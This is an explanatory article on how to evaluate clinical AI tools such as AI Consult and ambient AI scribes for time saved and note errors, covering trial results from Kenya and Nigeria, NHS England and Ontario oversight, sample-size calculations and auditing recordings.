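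The most direct way to find out what the extra time contributes is to randomize the time as well as the tool. An evaluator could give clinicians either 10 or 15 minutes for a visit and let chance decide both the limit and whether they have the tool. Suppose the results were:

| Treatment errors | 10-minute limit | 15-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30% | 24% |
| With the tool | 29% | 20% |

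Errors fall from 30% in 10-minute visits without the tool to 20% in 15-minute visits with it, but the five extra minutes alone account for 6 of those 10 points. Comparing only these two groups would wrongly attribute all 10 to the tool. The table also shows that the tool helps little when clinicians are in a hurry, because they have no time to act on its comments.

Some clinicians will run over the limit, but the evaluator should still analyze each visit by its assigned limit, because regrouping visits by actual length would bring back the original bias. Strict limits would be unsafe for some real patients, so the method suits simulated visits best. A clinic that already books both 10- and 15-minute slots could also assign suitable patients to them at random and let clinicians overrun when a patient needs it.

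Psychologists face a similar problem when they study speed and accuracy. They can sort a person's answers by response time and plot the accuracy in each time bin, a curve called a conditional accuracy function. But slow answers are often answers to hard questions, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if the person took longer over the same question. To find that out, psychologists set deadlines, for instance by playing a tone at a random moment and asking for an immediate answer.

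### A second trial with almost no extra time

Penda's clinics also took part in a trial designed to test patient outcomes, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025, and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

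| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts to increase use | Coaching, praise and comparison with colleagues | None added for the trial |
| Median time with and without AI Consult | 16.43 and 13.01 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |
| Quality of records with AI Consult | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher ratings for diagnosis, treatment and completeness |
| Patients' results with and without AI Consult | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure within 14 days |

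Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records. Records written with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. This means that if half of the records written without it reached a given rating, about 63% of those written with it would.

The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of AI Consult (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not a statistically significant difference.

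Slightly more patients had treatment failures with AI Consult than without it, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower with AI Consult. One likely reason for the difference is that the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to each group. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. If the clinics with more AI patients also tended to have more treatment failures, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the decrease in the adjusted odds. A reader could easily take it to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures.

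The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers planned it on the optimistic assumption that AI Consult would cut treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

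### Why did the extra time nearly disappear?

Agweyu and colleagues describe consultations with AI Consult as slightly longer, although both medians were 11 minutes. The middle half of visits lasted 8 to 17 minutes with the tool and 7 to 17 without it. A test comparing all the visit lengths gave a p-value of 0.031 and a difference of between zero and one minute. This test probably overstates the certainty, because the researchers added it after the trial and it treats every visit as independent, even though some clinicians are consistently faster than others. Even so, a difference of more than three minutes, like the one in the earlier study, looks unlikely in this trial.

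The two studies may have measured different things. Clinicians without AI Consult had a median of 13 minutes in the earlier study and 11 in the trial, so the studies may have started or stopped timing at different points, or their patients may have differed. The coaching to write notes during the visit could also have affected the two measures differently.

The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Ignoring a comment takes only a few seconds, so if clinicians acted on fewer comments than in the earlier study, they would have saved time but lost some of the benefit. The review panel considered 91.8% of the red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so clinicians could evidently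 have used the tool more.

Previous experience with AI Consult may also have reduced the difference in time between the groups. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain of clinics and with a new random assignment, so many clinicians in both groups had probably used AI Consult in the preceding weeks. Those who still had it could deal with its comments faster, and those who had lost it may have kept the habit of writing fuller notes. These effects would also shrink the differences in note quality and patient outcomes.

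Finally, clinicians in the trial could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. Copying is faster than typing, so it can make a note fuller without making the visit much longer. If copying explains much of the result, the higher ratings are partly ratings of text the AI wrote.

The trial can't separate these explanations, so a clinic considering AI Consult shouldn't assume that it will add three minutes to each visit, or that it will add none. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, or one every 10 to 12 minutes. At that pace, 3.4 more minutes per patient would mean about one fewer patient an hour, so a busy clinic should measure any added time in its own visits before it commits.

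Comparing errors between visits of the same length could mislead in the trial, even though the median visit times were nearly equal in the two groups. AI Consult could have lengthened some visits and shortened others without changing the median. The 11-minute visits in the two groups could then involve different kinds of patients.

### Do fuller notes mean better care?

In both Nairobi studies, physicians judged the quality of care from the record, so a clinician who writes more can get a better rating without treating the patient any differently. Suppose a clinician sees pus on a child's tonsils and prescribes an antibiotic but doesn't mention the pus in the note. The reviewer sees no reason for the antibiotic, and the rating guide in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* gives the lowest score to any antibiotic that the documented findings don't justify. If AI Consult prompts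 the clinician to describe the tonsils, the reviewer no longer records a treatment error, although the child gets the same drug.

The results partly fit this concern. The largest reduction in errors was in history and examination, where writing more helps most directly. Missing documentation of the relevant physical examination fell from 45.2% of records to 34.3%. Some of those examinations may have taken place in both groups but been written down only in the AI group. The reviewers were blinded, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Blinding keeps them from favoring one group, but they still can't know whether an unrecorded examination took place.

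A fuller note has some value even if the treatment stays the same, because the next clinician can see what the last one found. This improves the record, but an evaluator shouldn't count it as a prevented treatment error.

Clinicians also appear to have changed the care they gave. In the earlier study, some removed an unnecessary drug after a red warning, and the share of visits with inappropriate medication fell from 59.4% to 52.3%. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, a reduction that better wording in the notes can't explain by itself. This was more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. However, the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got antibiotics appropriately, or in how clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure and malnutrition.

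Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the concern more directly in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, which studied health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, the health worker drafted a care plan, received AI feedback on it, and could then revise it. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Because both versions were for the same patient, neither visit length nor the mix of cases could distort the comparison.

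The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans. But Abaluck and colleagues report that the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With AI feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infections and anemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested for.

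This is good evidence that reviewers who see only the notes can overestimate an AI tool's benefit. The Nigerian study involved only two clinics with different health workers, so it doesn't show that the benefit in Nairobi wasn't real. Still, the Nairobi results depend on the kind of review that was too favorable in Nigeria.

It is hard to settle the question by looking at whether patients recover. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham release that many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that get better without treatment, so even much better decisions may hardly change the results. Patients' behavior can also be misleading. In the earlier study, patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Patients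 who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it.

An evaluator therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the clinician's note. A second clinician can examine a sample of the patients, as in Nigeria. Actors can present the same symptoms to clinicians with and without the tool, so the evaluator knows the correct diagnosis in advance. Pharmacy records show which drugs patients received, and an audio recording shows whether the clinician gave the advice the note mentions. These methods cost too much to use for every visit, but checking a few hundred visits would show whether the records with better ratings also describe better care.

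## How to test a tool on time and errors together

An AI tool passes a fair test if clinicians save time with it and their signed notes contain few or no additional serious errors. Showing both takes a comparison group, recordings of the visits and far more notes than most pilots review. The procedure has six steps:

1. Measure how long clinicians take now and how many of their signed notes contain a serious error.
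2. Randomly assign the tool to clinicians or to clinic sessions.
3. Before the first visit, choose one time outcome and one serious-error outcome, and write down how to measure them.
4. Also before the first visit, set the non-inferiority margin (the largest increase in serious errors you would tolerate) and calculate how many notes you need.
5. Record visits in both groups, and have reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings.
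6. Repeat a smaller version of the test after each software update.

### What NHS England asks for and what Ontario's auditor found

NHS England asks for parts of this procedure in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Each hospital or practice must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log listing the ways the tool could harm patients. Clinicians must approve every output before anyone acts on it. The organization must keep auditing its clinical notes, and must collect and analyze its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may last up to four months, during which suppliers must meet all the usual rules.

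Each organization defines its own measures of accuracy, so a hospital must decide how many errors are too many. More guidance on evaluation and monitoring will follow in 2026 and 2027, according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Meanwhile, a national planning framework directs NHS organizations to deploy scribes "at pace". In *Ambient voice technology in health care*, Shand and Morris (2025) argue that the NHS needs to learn faster as well as move faster, and call for consistent metrics.

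Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them, but the results hardly affected which ones it approved. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave vendors recordings of two simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Nine scribes fabricated information, such as a statement that no masses were found. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit, and six missed them in both.

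These figures aren't error rates for ordinary visits, because they come from unedited notes on two recordings. Every scribe processed the same two, so a single unclear drug name could explain all 12 wrong drugs.

Accuracy was worth only 4% of a vendor's score, while the vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Vendors also processed the recordings themselves and sent in the notes. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

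The auditor recommended a higher weighting and a minimum score for accuracy, live demonstrations, and software that makes clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but rejected the higher weighting. It will consider live demonstrations and look into whether mandatory confirmation is feasible. Confirmation would be weak protection, since a clinician can tick a box without reading the note.

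*If AI scribes were the test run*, an article by Ontario doctors in Healthy Debate, argues that Supply Ontario's reliance on unverified information from vendors matters more than the scribes' errors. England's supplier registry has a similar weakness because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Buyers in both places still need to test the tools themselves.

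### Randomizing clinicians or sessions

If a hospital randomizes clinicians, each one has the tool either throughout the trial or not at all, so all her evening work belongs to one group. If the hospital randomizes sessions, the same clinician might use the tool on Tuesday morning but not on Tuesday afternoon. Comparing her sessions with each other cancels out most of the differences between fast and slow writers. However, if she finishes notes from both sessions at 9 pm, the evaluator has to divide that time between them. She may also carry habits from one kind of session into the other. The hospital should randomize sessions after patients have booked, and then stop staff from moving difficult patients between them.

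### Choosing the outcomes and the margin

The measure of time should match the reason for buying the tool. For an AI scribe, total EHR time per visit, including evenings, is a good choice if the log captures the time clinicians spend reading drafts. For a checking tool, attending time is more useful. The evaluator should compare all visits in each group rather than only those of the same length.

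The error outcome can be the share of signed notes with at least one serious error. The evaluator needs to set both the definition of a serious error and the reviewers' instructions, because both affect the count. Fox and colleagues published their complete instructions, so another evaluator could start from those.

A margin of 3 percentage points would allow serious errors to rise from 5% of notes to almost 8%. For a clinician who signs 4,400 notes a year, that is up to 132 more notes with a serious error. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin, which requires a larger trial.

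Low use can make a risky tool look safe. Suppose clinicians use a scribe in 30% of visits, and it adds 5 percentage points to the rate of serious errors in those visits. The overall rate rises by only 1.5 points, half the 3-point margin. An evaluator can ask clinicians to use the tool in every suitable visit during the trial, or reduce the margin in proportion to expected use, which at 30% would lower it from 3 points to 0.9.

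### How many notes the trial needs

If the tool makes no difference to errors, the number of notes needed is:

notes per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided 2.5% test, so a tool that raises the error rate by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so a tool that adds no errors has an 80% chance of passing. With serious errors in 5% of notes and a margin of 3 percentage points, each group needs about 830 notes.

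That number assumes that every note is independent. In practice, a careful clinician makes fewer errors in all her notes, so 20 notes from one person provide less information than 20 notes from 20 people. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one clinician's notes are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If the hospital randomizes clinicians, it has to multiply the number of notes by:

1 + (notes per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

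With 20 notes per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95. The trial then needs about 1,615 notes per group, or 3,230 in total, from about 162 clinicians.

| Margin | Notes per group if all are independent | Notes per group with 20 per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,460 | 14,540 |
| 2 points | 1,860 | 3,640 |
| 3 points | 830 | 1,615 |
| 5 points | 300 | 580 |

Auditing more notes from each clinician is an inefficient way to make up for having too few clinicians. Auditing 40 notes each reduces the number of clinicians the trial needs per group from 81 to 61, but increases the number of notes per group from 1,615 to about 2,440. With 41 or fewer clinicians per group, no number of notes is enough.

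A smaller hospital should randomize sessions instead. Each clinician then contributes notes to both groups, so differences in how careful clinicians are largely cancel out. If the tool affects all clinicians similarly, about 830 notes per group may be enough. A hospital with 31 clinicians would then need about 27 notes with the tool and 27 without it from each clinician.

The 5% error rate is an assumption, close to what physicians at UC Davis reported for unedited drafts. Step 1 replaces it with a local figure for signed notes. An audit that finds serious errors in 10 of 200 notes gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. If the true rate is 10%, the trial needs about 1,570 independent notes per group instead of 830.

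### Why a small pilot can show saved minutes but not rare harm

A pilot can measure time at every visit, but only about one visit in 20 produces a note with a serious error. Suppose the time spent on notes has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and a scribe saves 1 minute per visit. If the notes are independent, a pilot with 250 notes per group has an 80% chance of detecting the saving.

The same 250 notes would contain only 12 or 13 serious errors. Even if both groups had an error rate of 5%, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −3.8 to +3.8 percentage points. The pilot could therefore show convincingly that the scribe saves time without ruling out an increase in serious errors from 5% to almost 9%. Even if reviewers find no errors in 100 notes, the true rate could still be about 3%.

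*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which describes the Davis pilot, also shows how hard it is to get busy clinicians to rate notes. The organizers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but the median physician rated 11, despite repeated reminders. Collecting the notes was easy, since the physicians produced thousands in two months. NHS England's four-month limit therefore leaves enough time to collect notes, but a hospital also needs enough clinicians and reviewers.

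### Auditing the signed notes

Reviewers need recordings of visits from both groups. In the comparison group, the AI scribe can record the visit and keep its draft hidden while the clinician writes her own note. Reviewers should list the important facts in a recording before reading the note. They shouldn't know which group a note comes from, although they may sometimes recognize the style of an AI draft.

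Reviewing 3,230 notes once would take about 610 hours at 11.4 minutes per note, the average time clinicians needed to review AI summaries in the study by Bedi and colleagues. AI models could search for errors first, but they may assess AI-written text differently from clinicians' own writing. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the models' decisions in each group, including notes in which the models found no errors.

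The Davis physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in their rating form. That makes the form practical for routine monitoring, but it can't replace an audit against recordings.

### Should clinics keep the recordings?

An audit depends on recordings that privacy regulators want clinics to delete. According to the law firm BLG's summary, *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), regulators in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta want clinics to delete audio and transcripts once a clinician has validated the note, except in exceptional cases. British Columbia also expects periodic accuracy audits, which is hard to reconcile with deleting the recordings.

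The regulators have good reasons. Recordings include remarks about relatives and other personal details that a clinician would leave out of a note. They also contain the patient's voice, which is extremely difficult to anonymize, according to *PIPA and AI scribes*, from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC). Guidance from Quebec's medical college suggests destroying recordings once the note is final, but most Canadian colleges don't address whether doctors must keep them, according to CMPA, an association that gives Canadian doctors legal help.

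NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lets clinics in England keep recordings after the clinician signs the note if they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. But the guidance suggests telling patients that the clinic will delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A clinic that keeps recordings for an audit has to change this wording, or it will mislead its patients. The guidance covers only individual care, not research, so a hospital should get separate advice before it records visits for a comparison group.

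Patients in England can request a copy of any recording the clinic still holds, and the clinic must pause deletion when they do. By contrast, a judge in Washington state ruled that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes, much like handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

A reasonable compromise is to keep recordings only from a random sample of visits, with the patient's express consent, and delete them when the reviewers have finished. Clinics should ask for consent in the same way in both groups so that refusals don't make the groups differ. Reviewers could also list the medical facts from each recording within a few days and then delete the audio. They could still check the signed note against the list later, but they couldn't replay the audio to settle a dispute about a drug name.

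### Groups to check separately

A good average can hide poor results for some patients. Suppose one visit in ten uses an interpreter, and a scribe raises the rate of serious errors in those visits from 5% to 12% without affecting the others. The overall rate would rise by only 0.7 percentage points, and the scribe would pass a trial with 1,615 notes per group that found exactly this increase.

The evaluator should identify such visits in advance:

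| Group | How to find the visits | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreted visits | Interpreter bookings | Whether the note matches both languages, with a reviewer who speaks them |
| Masks | Clinics where staff or patients wear them | Misheard drug names and doses |
| Background noise | Emergency bays and other loud rooms | Missing facts and invented details that fill gaps |
| Accents and speech disorders | First language or diagnosis in the record | Misheard words and statements attributed to the wrong person |
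| Complex patients | Number of diagnoses and drugs before the visit | Missing problems and mixed-up treatments |

NHS England warns that scribes may work less well for people with some accents, dialects or speech disorders, and for people who speak English as a second language. It also asks organizations to monitor whether any groups hesitate to seek care because they object to being recorded. In Ontario, vendors had to describe how they controlled bias but didn't have to provide test results.

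A trial with 1,615 notes per arm would include about 160 interpreted visits in each arm, which gives only about a 60% chance of detecting the increase from 5% to 12%. About 245 per arm would give an 80% chance, so the evaluator should audit extra interpreted visits. Checking five subgroups also creates about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. If one subgroup has a surprising result, reviewers should audit a new sample from it before anyone acts on the result.

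### What to do with the result

The tool passes on errors if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates is below the margin. Suppose a trial with 1,615 notes per group finds serious errors in 5.0% of notes without the tool and 5.5% with it. The interval runs from a decrease of 1.6 percentage points to an increase of 2.6, so the tool passes. If the rate with the tool is 6.0% instead, the upper end is 3.2 points and the tool fails. This result doesn't prove that the tool causes harm, because the interval also includes a decrease in errors.

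| Result | Sensible decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, errors within the margin | Adopt it and keep auditing | Clinicians gain time, and any increase in errors is probably small | Even a small increase can harm patients |
| Faster, errors not shown to be within the margin | Delay adoption, then improve checking or run a larger trial | Clinicians would gain the time while patients bore the risk | Clinicians wait for a tool that may be safe |
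| Not faster, errors within the margin | Adopt it only for another benefit worth the price | Clinicians may find their work less tiring | The money could pay for staff instead |
| Not faster, errors not shown to be within the margin | Reject it | No time saving makes up for the risk | A later version may do better |

A tool that makes visits slower can still be worth having if it prevents errors. If a checking tool adds one minute to each visit and reduces the share of notes with serious errors from 5% to 3%, clinicians spend 50 extra minutes for each faulty note they avoid. That is slightly less than the 57 minutes per error in the earlier example of careful checking, and it is time well worth spending if the error is a wrong dose of a dangerous drug.

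The strongest reason to refuse the extra time is that it also leaves less time for other patients. One extra minute per visit adds up to 20 minutes over 20 visits, about the length of an appointment. A patient who can't get that appointment has no note, so an audit of notes will miss any harm from the delay. A cancer clinic that prescribes dangerous drugs might reasonably accept the extra time, while a walk-in clinic with a full waiting room might not.

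A hospital that hopes to detect a decrease from 5% to 3% has to plan for about 1,500 independent notes per group, or about 2,930 if each clinician contributes 20.

### After each software update

A trial result applies to the version of the software that clinicians used, and hospitals may not know which version that was. Fox and colleagues couldn't obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only date their results. OIPC BC recommends that clinics require vendors to get permission before updating the software. This is meant to protect privacy, but evaluators could also use the permission requests to know when to test again.

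Few hospitals could audit 3,230 notes after every update. An easier check is to play recordings of the same simulated visits to the old and new versions and compare the drafts. The recordings contain no patient information, so the hospital can keep them indefinitely. However, the comparison can't show whether clinicians have started checking drafts less carefully. The Davis team suggests monitoring how many notes clinicians leave unedited or edit heavily, since a change in either number could be an early sign that they have.

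The hospital can also audit 100 signed notes a month. If 5% of notes usually contain a serious error, reviewers will find 10 or more such notes in only about 3% of months by chance. If an update doubles the rate to 10%, that will happen in about 55% of months, giving them roughly an 80% chance of noticing within two months. A smaller increase, from 5% to 8%, could easily go unnoticed for longer.
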